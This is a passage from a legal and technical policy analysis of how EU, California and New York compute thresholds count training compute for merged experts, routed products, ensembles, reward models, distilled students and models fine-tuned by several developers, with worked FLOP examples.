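The joined models in these three studies all come from a shared base, for technical reasons. Branch-Train-MiX averages the attention parts, which works badly for models with different origins. Shi and colleagues found that even copies of one model drifted too far apart when each trained without the frozen partner. In a test with four experts, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8. *MixtureKit* (2025), which presents a toolkit for building mixtures of experts, describes a design that might handle dissimilar models better. It keeps every constituent model intact and adds layers that translate between their internal representations and those of a central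 "hub". Still, a developer with ten models of 10^25 FLOP would more likely have branched them from one base than trained them all from scratch.

### Which answer fits the evidence

The results partly support the analogy with ensembles. In Morrison and colleagues' experiment, the joined model was only about as good as the relevant expert in each subject. It scored 56.2 in mathematics, compared with 55.8 for the mathematics expert, and 49.9 in code, compared with 50.4 for the code expert. But it could handle all the subjects, while no expert scored above 40 overall, and that breadth is itself a capability for a law about general-purpose models.

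FlexOlmo's joined model also outperformed each of its parts in the four-expert test. On a group of nine multiple-choice benchmarks, it scored 71.0, while the public model scored 68.4 and every specialist scored lower still. The same test compared it with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model whose experts trained together. With equal training compute, the separately trained version scored slightly higher, 47.8 to 46.3. With the same data and about twice the compute, the ordinary model scored 51.5, higher than FlexOlmo.

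The equal-compute comparison is a strong argument against counting only the largest constituent. If operations used to train separate experts improve the finished model about as much as operations used for joint training, they should count about as much. All of these experiments started from models with 7 billion weights, so the effect may be weaker at the scale of the thresholds. They also provide little evidence about combining ten unrelated models, for which the full total could greatly overstate what the combination can do.

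The study's recommendation also conflicts with its advice on models that handle several kinds of input. Erben and colleagues would add together the compute for separate text and image models that a developer fuses before release, but would count only the larger amount for separate mathematics and code models joined as experts. A mixture with an expert for images fits both descriptions. Counting every contributing run once, as the guidelines appear to require, avoids having to choose between the two methods.

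### Removing and replacing experts

Separate experts create another difficulty because a developer can later remove or replace them. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from FlexOlmo, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little. Morrison and colleagues' method lets a developer replace an outdated code expert without retraining the others.

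Removing an expert might lower a model's compute total. Suppose a provider has a joined model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and removes an expert whose separate training took 2 × 10^24. The remaining weights took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the European threshold. Under the lifecycle rule it is still the same model, but the guidelines don't explain whether the compute used to train the removed expert still counts toward the total. Subtracting that compute seems fair if the provider withdraws the larger version, but not if it continues to offer both.

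Subtraction also requires that training the expert has not changed the rest of the model. This is nearly true in FlexOlmo, because the shared parts stay frozen while each expert trains. In Morrison and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning also changes the attention parts, and the joined model uses an average of the changed versions. Deleting the code expert would therefore leave some effects of its training in the weights that every other expert uses.

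## Ensembles, routers and multi-model products

Joining experts produces one network with one set of weights. Many products instead keep several complete models apart and combine only their inputs and outputs, although the user sees a single name and a single text box. The common designs are these:

- *Router.* A program or small model reads each request and sends it to one of several models.
- *Ensemble.* Several models answer the same request, and the product takes a vote, averages their probabilities or picks one answer.
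- *Safety filter.* A separate model checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones.
- *Team of agents.* Several models divide up a long task, check one another's work and assemble the result.

ChatGPT is a well-documented example of routing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a "unified system" with a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. Smaller versions handle requests after a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models and which answers they prefer. The card lists five models besides the router. It also uses a sixth name, gpt-5-thinking-pro, for the reasoning model when it runs with more parallel computation per answer.

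OpenAI planned to integrate these abilities into a single model "in the near future". Seven months later, its reasoning model still had a separate card, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described the new flagship simply as a model, though that doesn't rule out a router in the product.

Suppose a similar product has a fast model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and a reasoning model trained with 8 × 10^25, each from its own base. Neither model exceeds the American threshold of 10^26, but together they total 1.4 × 10^26. If the models instead shared a base that accounted for 5 × 10^25 FLOP of each figure, counting that base once would bring the total down to 9 × 10^25, which is under the threshold.

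### The end-to-end training test

The Frontier Model Forum proposes counting parts as one model if the developer trained them end to end, meaning that the error in the final output determines the adjustments to all the parts together. If a developer combines independently trained models and then trains the result further to integrate them, the Forum also counts one model, and its total includes the compute used to train each original model. If a product uses models that were never trained together, each is a separate model with its own compute total. The Forum's example is a chat model with a separate safety filter.

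By this test, GPT-5 was a system of several models. OpenAI says it trains the router on user signals, but does not say it uses those signals to train the fast and reasoning models together with the router. An ensemble that only combines its models' outputs by vote is even more clearly several models.

The test depends on what happened in training, so a developer can't change the result by renaming the product. It also reflects a technical difference, because joint training can make two parts depend on each other, whereas a developer can replace a separate filter without changing the chat model.

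The Forum's test works less well when the joint training is brief, because it requires only that training be "at least partially" end to end and sets no minimum. Suppose a developer connects two unrelated models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each and trains the combination with another 10^22 FLOP. The two models, each below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, then count as one model of about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, although the joint training used less than 0.1% of the total compute.

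"Partially" is ambiguous in another way, because the developer could freeze both models and train only a small layer that connects them. The whole combination would take part in the calculation, but most of its weights wouldn't change. The Forum doesn't say whether that is enough.

The Commission's guidelines avoid part of this problem because paragraph 121 covers combined or integrated weights, with or without joint training. The two approaches compare as follows for the same pair of models:

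| What the developer does | Forum's test | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Puts a router in front of them | Two models of 6 × 10^24 | Two models of 6 × 10^24 |
| Joins them into one network and trains it briefly | One model of about 1.2 × 10^25 | One model of about 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Joins them into one network without joint training | Two models of 6 × 10^24, read literally | One model of 1.2 × 10^25 |

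The guidelines' answer in the last row is better. FlexOlmo worked almost as well without any joint training of the finished network, so the lack of such training is weak evidence that the parts are still separate models.

Teams of agents are harder to classify. A developer could train every model in a team by rewarding them all when the team succeeds. The models would exchange only text, so no error signal would pass directly between them, but each would learn to work with its partners. The Forum counts joint training because it integrates the parts. This training would also integrate them, but a literal reading of "end-to-end" might exclude it.

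Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, criticise the Forum's rule as a loophole that would let developers leave out large parts of their work. They would count all the compute a developer uses to develop a model, including discarded branches. They describe the Forum's rule as counting only end-to-end training, which is too harsh, since the Forum includes the parts' earlier training once they have trained jointly. But a developer near a threshold could avoid that count by skipping the joint training, though it would lose whatever improvement that training would have brought.

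Casper and colleagues' alternative would not necessarily add up the compute of all the models in a routed product. They define a system as one or more models combined with other software for a specific task. They give GPT-4o as an example of a model and ChatGPT running GPT-4o as an example of a system. Their alternative would count more compute toward each model's total, but applying it still requires knowing which model a project is developing. They leave open how to handle closely related models.

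They would probably exclude a safety filter's training compute even from a wider count, because they exempt work that only reduces risks to society. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions, since safety training can also improve capabilities and the two are hard to separate. Treating the filter as a separate model avoids this dispute. It also gives a developer near a threshold a small incentive to put safety work into a filter instead of the chat model's own weights.

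### Whether combinations outperform their members

Erben and colleagues give two reasons for not adding up the compute of an ensemble's members. First, combining answers changes no weights, so there is nothing new to count under their default rule. Second, they argue that ensembles typically don't produce capabilities beyond those of their members, so an ensemble is unlikely to have high-impact capabilities if no member has them.

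For routers and votes, part of the second claim is true by definition. A product that always returns one of its members' answers is wrong whenever all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this to calculate the most that such a product could gain over its best member:

maximum gain = (1 − β) − a

Here β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, and a is the accuracy of the best single model.

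Chen tested 15 models from nine providers. On a mix of four relatively easy benchmarks, the best model was right 92.3% of the time, and all the models failed on the same 3.3% of questions. A perfect router would therefore have scored 96.7%, a gain of 4.4 percentage points. On the harder benchmark MMLU-Pro, the best model scored 85.0% and a perfect router would have scored 97.0%.

Real routers captured almost none of this gain. On the easier mix, a simple trained router scored 90.6% on questions held back from training and the best single model scored 90.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. Two other, more sophisticated routers did worse than always using the best model. When Chen gave GPT-5-mini a summary of each model's strengths and had it choose, it picked the best overall model every time. Apparently, a question's wording is little help in predicting which model will be right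 when strong models disagree.

A majority vote can do worse than the best single model, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

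More careful ways of combining answers also fall well short of the ideal, which is to be right whenever at least one member is. *RE-PRESENT* (2026) tested two ensembles on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, one with models of 7 to 9 billion weights and the other with models of 14 to 32 billion. The best simple method added the logarithms of the probabilities that the members gave to each answer. It scored 80.3% with the smaller models, where at least one member was right on 92.9% of questions, and 86.7% with the larger models, where at least one was right on 95.4%.

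Some of that gap may come from luck, because when several models guess, one will often be right without having any skill the others lack. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) found that a large gap need not mean a large gain from combining models, and that routers helped only where training on different data had produced clear specialists.

These results are also evidence against measuring capability by the sum of the members' training compute. *OrchSLM* (2026) studied a pool of seven small models and found that accuracy with routing typically peaked at three or four, even though each added model increases the sum. Adding more models made it more likely that at least one had the right answer, but made that answer harder to identify.

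All of these experiments used questions whose answers a program can check, and in most of them the combination could only choose among answers its members had proposed. Chen's limit doesn't apply to a team of agents, because one model can build on another's partial work and produce an answer that no member would have reached alone.

The Japanese company Sakana AI sells such a product, called Fugu. Its *Sakana Fugu* describes a language model that either answers a request itself or delegates parts of it to a pool of models, including copies of itself, then checks and combines their work. Sakana AI reports that Fugu outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in applications such as automated research and mechanical design. The stronger version, Fugu Ultra, matched Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on leading benchmarks, although neither was in its pool.

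That is substantial evidence against the broad form of the JRC study's claim. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a team of models that performs as well as stronger models outside it could have such capabilities even if its members don't. However, the comparison comes from the company selling the product, and it doesn't separate the benefit of using different models from the benefit of using more computation per answer.

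Ten copies of one model working as a team may do much better than one copy, but the extra copies require no more training compute. Adding up the training compute of a team's different members would therefore be a poor measure of what the team can do. Erben and colleagues' conclusion is sound, although their second reason is too general. A law concerned with teams of agents would need to require tests of the finished system.

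### A model inside a system

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems. A model is a component that firms can integrate into many systems, and a system is the larger product that contains it. The compute threshold applies to models, so the total compute for a product with several models has no legal effect of its own.

But a provider keeps its duties for a model when it puts that model inside a product. According to the European Commission, a provider that integrates its own model into its own system and releases that system, such as a chatbot with a web interface, has also placed the model on the market. OpenAI is therefore responsible for every general-purpose model behind ChatGPT, including any that only the router can select. Under the lifecycle rule, those that descend from one large pre-training run would count as one model.

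Most routers and safety filters would not be general-purpose models. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, which it considers too narrow to qualify despite its compute. The same reasoning should apply to a model that only chooses where to send a request or only labels an answer as dangerous. Fugu's coordinating model is different because it can also answer requests. Sakana AI described it in an earlier announcement as a small language model, but a small model can still exceed the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. Whether it qualifies has no immediate consequence in Europe, because Sakana AI does not yet offer Fugu there.

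The rules leave a gap when several models, each below 10^25 FLOP, together match the most advanced models. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but the designation applies to a single model. The guidelines don't explain which model it would designate if the dangerous capability appeared only when the models were used together.

California's SB 53 draws the boundary less clearly. It defines an AI *model* as "an engineered or machine-based system" that can infer from its input how to generate outputs, much like the AI Act's definition of an AI *system*. A routed product such as GPT-5 arguably fits this wording and also meets the law's further conditions for a foundation model. On that reading, the hypothetical product with models of 6 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP would be a frontier model, because its combined compute is 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

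Other parts of SB 53 support counting each model separately. The sentence on compute describes one line of development from an original training run, not a collection of models. The law also defines deployment to include giving a third party a frontier model for "combination with other software", which treats the model as distinct from the software around it. Counting each model separately is the better reading, and under it neither model in the example would be covered. A regulator could still use the broad definition to argue for counting models together if a developer split one product among several models just below the threshold.

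Marketing language should not determine whether a product counts as one model under either law. Sakana AI sells Fugu as "a single foundation model", but that description doesn't merge the training histories of the models Fugu calls.

### Models that help with training

Developers also use models that users never encounter. In reinforcement learning, these include a reward model, which grades attempts, and often a value function, which estimates partway through an attempt how well it will turn out. These models affect what the main model learns, but their weights don't become part of it.

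The Commission excludes the compute used to *train* reward models and value functions. This is hard to reconcile with the general rule on compute that contributes to capabilities, because a reward model's grades determine which behaviour training encourages. The exclusion makes sense only if the unit being measured is the released model's weights and the earlier versions they were trained from, rather than the whole process that produced them.

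Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 1.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. It makes the reward model by training a copy of the base model with a further 6 × 10^23. The released model's own training, including the base model's pre-training, totals 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold, but adding the reward model's training brings the total to 1.01 × 10^25, just above it. If the developer had made the reward model from a larger, unrelated model, including that model's pre-training could make the total several times larger.

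Practical reasons favor the narrower unit. One reward model can help train many other models, and Erben and colleagues note that measuring how much an auxiliary model's own training improves the main model is exceptionally difficult. For an auxiliary model whose weights stay fixed, they recommend counting only the compute used to run it.

As an exception, they count both models when the two train together and each depends on the other. A value function often meets these conditions, because developers commonly train it alongside the main model on that model's own attempts. But the Commission explicitly excludes value functions, so the two approaches appear to give different totals for a common reinforcement learning method.

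The guidelines add that the exclusion applies "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model". Read literally, this could let a provider subtract a model's own training from its total if the model grades its own answers. A more sensible reading is that when a model also serves as a grader, the provider doesn't count its training twice.

Some methods use very little auxiliary compute. Erben and colleagues examined Tülu 405B, an openly documented model whose developer had a separate model grade pairs of answers and then trained Tülu to favour the better ones. Updating the weights and running a frozen reference copy of the model took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, against about 4 × 10^25 for the original model's training. The average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. The choice of unit makes little difference to a total like this, but it could matter more for developers that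 train large reward models for long periods of reinforcement learning.

California has no equivalent exclusion. SB 53 counts computing "for" reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an earlier model, which arguably includes training a reward model. A developer could answer that the law counts computing used to change the foundation model, and that the reward model is a separate model with its own total. The text supports either argument, so the same reward model could count in California but not in the EU.

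## Distilled models: whether the teacher's training counts

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Like a reward model, the teacher affects what the student learns, though the student may not reuse any of its weights. The teacher's training may have taken twenty times as much compute as the student's, so the student can be far below a threshold or well above it depending on whether the law counts the teacher's training.

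### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pre-training, the text supplies one right answer at each position. After "The capital of Australia is", the right token is "Canberra", and all other guesses are equally wrong. In knowledge distillation, the student also learns from the teacher's whole prediction, which might be 90% for "Canberra", 6% for "Sydney" and almost nothing for "banana". The process has four steps:

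1. The developer trains a teacher or obtains one.
2. The teacher processes a text and gives a probability to every possible next token at each position.
3. The student makes its own predictions for the same text.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

A common measure of the difference between the two predictions is

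Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum is over every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical.

In a simpler method, the teacher generates text, such as worked solutions, and the student trains on it in the usual way. It works even when the developer can access the teacher only through a service that returns text. Epoch AI classifies this method as synthetic data generation rather than knowledge distillation, but developers commonly call both distillation.

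### Three separate costs

Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, to run it and to train the student. Training each model takes about 6 × N × D operations, and running the teacher takes about 2 × N operations per token, where N is the model's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it is trained on.

Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 500 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer then trains a student with 50 billion weights, from random starting values, on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Computing the teacher's probabilities for all 20 trillion tokens takes another 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

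| What counts towards the student | Total | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 2.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| All three costs | 1.46 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Running the teacher takes more compute here than training the student, which is common. When both process the same text, this happens whenever the teacher has more than three times as many active weights as the student.

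The distillation method also affects the total. If the teacher instead wrote 1 trillion of the student's 20 trillion training tokens, and the rest came from ordinary text, running the teacher would take only 1 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total, excluding the teacher's training, would be 7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold. If the developer had the teacher write 10 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth, the total would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

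### The Commission counts running the teacher but not training it

The European Commission excludes compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation" from the student's cumulative total, but includes compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. The middle row of the table is therefore the best reading of what counts toward the 10^25 threshold, and the student is presumed to pose systemic risk.

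A provider could dispute that result because the paragraph on synthetic data refers to generating data, while the teacher in the example only assigns probabilities to existing text. But the general rule covers all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and the exclusion applies only to the teacher's training. The compute used to run the teacher should therefore count whether the teacher generates data or assigns probabilities to existing text. A sentence in the guidelines confirming this would be useful, since the disputed compute is twice the threshold.

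The treatment of synthetic data leaves two further openings:

- *Publishing the data.* The Commission excludes the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because providers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. That reason doesn't apply to a provider's own output. If a provider published everything its teacher wrote, it could still claim the exclusion, although its competitors would get the data too. The guidelines don't specify how early it would have to publish.
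- *Calling discarded data an experiment.* Discarded samples count, but experiments in synthetic data generation that fail, and whose results the provider discards, do not. A provider that generates ten batches and trains on one could describe the other nine as failed experiments.

The lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP applies only to compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights. Suppose a provider uses 9 × 10^22 FLOP to train a student with 1 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. A teacher with 70 billion weights would need 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP to generate that much text, but this compute would not count, so the student would stay below the threshold.

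This small student would have exceeded the threshold in the Commission's April 2025 draft. According to Orrick, the draft proposed about 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models, and the student used nine times that. The Commission raised the figure after concluding that the smaller models among its reference examples were unrepresentative because they were non-commercial research projects. It left an exception for models below the new threshold that are unusually general and competent. A well-distilled student is an obvious candidate, since distillation is meant to get more ability from less training.

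### Whether the student is a version of the teacher

Excluding the teacher's training fits awkwardly with the lifecycle rule, which treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model. The Commission lists distillation, merging weights and storing weights at lower precision among the techniques that make it hard to tell where a model begins and ends.

If a student is a later version of its teacher, it is part of a model already above 10^25 FLOP, so excluding the teacher's training from the student's total makes little difference. The provider must assess the student's systemic risks but can use the teacher's documentation. If the teacher entered the EU market before August 2025, the student might also get the teacher's extra time to comply. If the student is a separate model, it has its own compute total, documentation and compliance deadline.

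The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge reads the guidelines as counting the compute used to create the original model, so smaller variants remain general-purpose models if the larger one qualified. This reading is sensible for a model that the provider has only stored at lower numerical precision, because its weights come directly from the original. For distillation, the reading conflicts with the explicit exclusion.

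The two rules fit together best if the student's starting weights determine the answer:

- *Random weights.* The student in the main example had its own large pre-training run, so it is a new model and the teacher's training doesn't count.
- *The teacher's weights.* If the provider deletes some of the teacher's layers and trains the rest to imitate the original, the student descends from the teacher's pre-training run. The Commission's rule on reused weights then brings in the compute that trained them.
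- *A third model's weights.* If the provider trains an existing small model on the teacher's answers, the student is a version of the small model.

The difference between the first two cases affects well-known student models such as DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that began with every second layer of its teacher, BERT. A provider that did the same today could not exclude the teacher's training just by calling the process distillation.

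The Commission's wording complicates this reading, because the exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". As with the matching phrase for reward models, the sensible interpretation is that a model's training isn't counted twice when it learns from its own outputs. Read literally, the exclusion would let a provider remove a model's entire pre-training from its total by adding a round of self-distillation.

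### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version the legislature first passed, explicitly covered distillation. A model counted as a "frontier model" if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A model also counted if it was produced by knowledge distillation from a model that met that test and the student's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

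"Compute cost" included only the final training run, at average cloud prices. The $5 million threshold therefore counted the cost of training the student but not of running the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training a model with 10^26 operations costs around $100 million. At that price per operation, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations. The student in the main example would cost about $6 million to train, so it would be covered. If cloud prices fell by a fifth, its cost would drop below $5 million and it would no longer be covered.

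This clause avoided the problem of adding up compute across models, since a regulator had to establish only that the teacher was a frontier model and that the student cost enough. But its definition of knowledge distillation left several gaps:

- It required "supervised learning", which might exclude a student that learns by reinforcement learning from a teacher's grades.
- The student had to be smaller than the teacher, so distilling into a model of the same size didn't count.
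- The student also needed "similar or equivalent capabilities", with no test of similarity.
- The teacher had to qualify by its own compute and cost. A student of a student was outside the clause.

The clause also expanded the set of covered models more than the set of covered developers. The bill's duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. A company that trained its own qualifying teacher had already spent more than that. A newcomer that spent $6 million distilling someone else's teacher would have made a frontier model but would have had no duties. It would have needed to train 17 such students to become a large developer.

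The governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced its definitions with ones that mention neither distillation nor a minimum training cost. The companion bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same definitions. Under the final act, a distilled model is a frontier model only if it meets the ordinary test of 10^26 operations.

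### Whether California's law reaches a student

California's SB 53 applies the same test. Its text, as recorded in the AI-law database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), counts the original training run and later modifications that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". Distillation doesn't modify the teacher, so the teacher's training doesn't count towards the student, even though the teacher comes before the student and may well be a foundation model.

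Whether the compute used to run the teacher counts is less certain. A regulator could argue that computing the teacher's probabilities is part of "computing for the original training run", since the student couldn't train without them. In the main example, this would raise the total only to 2.6 × 10^25 operations, so the student would remain outside the law. SB 53 still covers very large students. Training one with 400 billion weights on 50 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model even without counting the teacher's compute.

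A developer can't completely escape either state's law by keeping its teacher private as what Pistillo and Villalobos call an "incognito" model. A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer even if it never releases the model, and a large frontier developer must report on catastrophic risks from internal use. But a developer doesn't need to publish a transparency report for a student below the threshold, and it must report critical safety incidents only for frontier models. California encourages, but doesn't require, incident reports about other foundation models.

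Curl (2025) argues in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that California may need to count the teacher's compute. Otherwise a developer could train a large teacher and sell a smaller model that has frontier capabilities but isn't covered by the law. Curl writes that the state's Department of Technology can update the definition, but under SB 53 the department can only recommend that the legislature change it. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

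The department must aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A developer that plans to train its own teacher can estimate the teacher's training compute in advance. Verifying that compute would be much harder for an outsider, because a finished student's files don't identify its teacher.

### Arguments for and against counting the teacher

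The best argument for counting the teacher's training is that the teacher largely determines what the student can learn. Epoch AI makes this point and notes that compute policies typically count only the student's run. Companies already use distillation for major releases. Meta, for example, trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with help from a larger one called Behemoth.

Casper and colleagues consider a teacher's training integral to a student's development and would count it when the same developer trained both models. They would exempt an open teacher that the developer downloaded free from someone else, since anyone can use it and its history may be untraceable. A teacher's training might still count if the student's developer had released the teacher within about the previous six months. This would prevent developers from publishing a teacher just to lower the student's total.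 The Commission could set a similar limit for published synthetic data. A developer that pays to query a closed teacher would count the compute used for those queries, estimating it from market prices if necessary.

Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out the training of R1, the reasoning model V3 learned from. Adding R1's compute to V3's could count some training twice, because the R1 that DeepSeek released was built on V3's base model. If reinforcement learning added about a fifth to the base model's compute, as Epoch AI estimates for the related R1-Zero, adding R1's full total to V3's would give about 2.2 times the base model's compute, while counting each run once would give about 1.2 times.

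Totals can still grow over generations even if each run is counted only once. Suppose a developer trains three models with 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP, training each later one partly on text the previous one generated. If every teacher's training counts, the third model has a total of 1.4 × 10^26, and any model trained on its output starts above the American threshold. Even the student with 1 billion weights would exceed it, with a total more than 1,500 times its own training compute.

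Tracing the teacher's compute is another serious problem. Curl concedes that developers often don't disclose their training compute, and that counting the teacher blurs the line between models. A student may also have several teachers, or learn from web pages that contain the outputs of unidentified models. A rule that counted only teachers trained by the same developer would avoid most of these difficulties, but it would give developers a reason to use other developers' models as teachers.

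The link between a teacher's compute and a student's ability is also weak. Doubling the teacher's training doesn't double what a small student can learn, and a student sometimes learns less from a much stronger teacher, which researchers call the capacity gap. Epoch AI criticizes leaving out the teacher's compute, but acknowledges that researchers still poorly understand how the different uses of compute contribute to capabilities.

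### How much compute distillation saves

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related techniques can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to about ten times. They rely on several kinds of result:

- Orca, a language model with 13 billion weights that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.
- TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, and DistilBERT was 40% smaller.
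- MiniMA took a fiftieth of the compute of its teacher, Llama 2 7B.
- In "kickstarting", where an already trained agent guides a new one, the new agent matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps.
- In "reincarnation", which reuses earlier agents in reinforcement learning, developers needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match the previous model and 2 to 5 times less to surpass it.

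The language-model figures on this list are weak evidence for a tenfold saving. They compare the student with its teacher, which is usually more capable, so part of the saving comes from the student being less capable. The TinyBERT and DistilBERT figures measure model size rather than compute. The kickstarting and reincarnation comparisons are fairer, but they involve reinforcement-learning agents.

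A better test compares a distilled language model with an ordinary one that performs equally well. In one such comparison, plotted by Pistillo and Villalobos, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute. More recent writing hasn't settled the figure. Epoch AI's 2025 article cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but that model is several years old, tiny by current standards and began with some of its teacher's weights.

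These savings also leave out the compute used to run the teacher. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, an ordinary model as good as the student in the main example would need 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The student's European total of 2.6 × 10^25 is less than half of that. If distillation cut it by a factor of 2.5, the ordinary model would need 1.5 × 10^25, and the student would have the higher total. The Commission's rule can therefore offset much or all of the saving even without counting the teacher's training.

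Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators either cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The first option has no minimum cost, unlike New York's clause, so it would cover even tiny students. The second depends on the doubtful estimate that distillation reduces the compute needed tenfold. If the reduction were 2.5 times, the equivalent American threshold would be 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

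In Europe, a lower threshold would also count the teacher twice for some students, because the compute used to run the teacher already counts toward the student's total. The case for a lower threshold is stronger when the teacher writes relatively little text. In the earlier variation, where the teacher wrote 1 trillion tokens, the student's total was only 7 × 10^24 FLOP. If that student matched the most advanced models, it would still count as a systemic-risk model under the AI Act, but its compute total would not require the provider to notify the Commission.

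## Models built by more than one developer

When one firm fine-tunes a model that another firm trained, the finished weights are the product of both firms' compute, but the law has to assign duties to a particular firm. It can count all the compute used to produce the weights, or only what the modifying firm used. For most modifiers, the second figure is far smaller, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% as much compute as pre-training.

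Suppose firm A uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train an open model (one whose weights anyone can download). Firm B downloads it and trains it further with 10^24 FLOP. The modified model has had 1.21 × 10^26 FLOP of training, which is above the American threshold of 10^26, but B contributed only a hundredth of the threshold amount.

### Whether a modifier is a "frontier developer" in California

Curl reads SB 53 as probably counting the base model's pre-training when a firm fine-tunes an open model. Airbnb, for example, extensively uses Qwen, a set of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Under this reading, if Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer, although its business has nothing to do with advancing AI. This assumes that the Qwen model was trained with close to 10^26 operations or more, which nobody outside Alibaba can confirm because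 the company hasn't disclosed the figure.

Curl's argument relies on the definition of a frontier *model*, which includes compute from the original training run. But SB 53 puts its duties on frontier *developers*, whose definition Curl doesn't discuss. As CounselStack reproduces it, a frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Airbnb would have used only the compute for its own fine-tuning. Under this wording, the modified model can be a frontier model without making Airbnb a frontier developer.

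The text favours this second reading. If anyone who modified a frontier model became a frontier developer, the words about what "the person" has used would add very little. Curl's reading would also cover far more people than the Airbnb example implies. SB 53 gives smaller frontier developers duties too, including transparency reports, although Curl describes it as applying to companies with revenue above $500 million. A student who fine-tuned A's model on a rented chip and put the result online would be a frontier developer, and a popular open model above the threshold could have thousands of such developers.

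Some doubt remains because the definition measures a person's compute against "the technical specifications" for frontier models, which include the sentence that counts the original training run. A regulator could therefore argue that B's compute includes A's run, though this strains the phrase "the person has used". However, the legislature may have written that phrase mainly to cover developers whose training is unfinished. If so, the phrase is weaker evidence that the legislature considered developers who modify another developer's model at all.

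Counting only each firm's own compute can leave a frontier model with no frontier developer. Suppose A trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and B, an unrelated company, adds 5 × 10^25. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26 operations, so neither is a frontier developer. Nobody has to publish a transparency report for the model or report its safety incidents.

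Curl worries about this too, and names Cursor, the legal software company Harvey and the chatbot company Character.AI as firms that could stay outside the law by fine-tuning open models. The smaller a firm's share of the training compute, the more it would gain. A company that contributes 85%, as Cursor did for Composer 2.5, passes 10^26 by itself once the model's total reaches about 1.18 × 10^26, so the two readings differ only for totals between 10^26 and that figure. A company that contributes 1% would not pass 10^26 until the total reached 10^28.

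When three firms work on a model, its total compute under SB 53 becomes uncertain, because the law counts the original run and the modifications that "the developer" applies. If A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, B adds 3 × 10^25 and C adds 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. But if C is "the developer", the provision expressly covers only A's original run and C's modifications, which come to 8 × 10^25. A regulator could still include B's share, because the provision sets a minimum for what counts.

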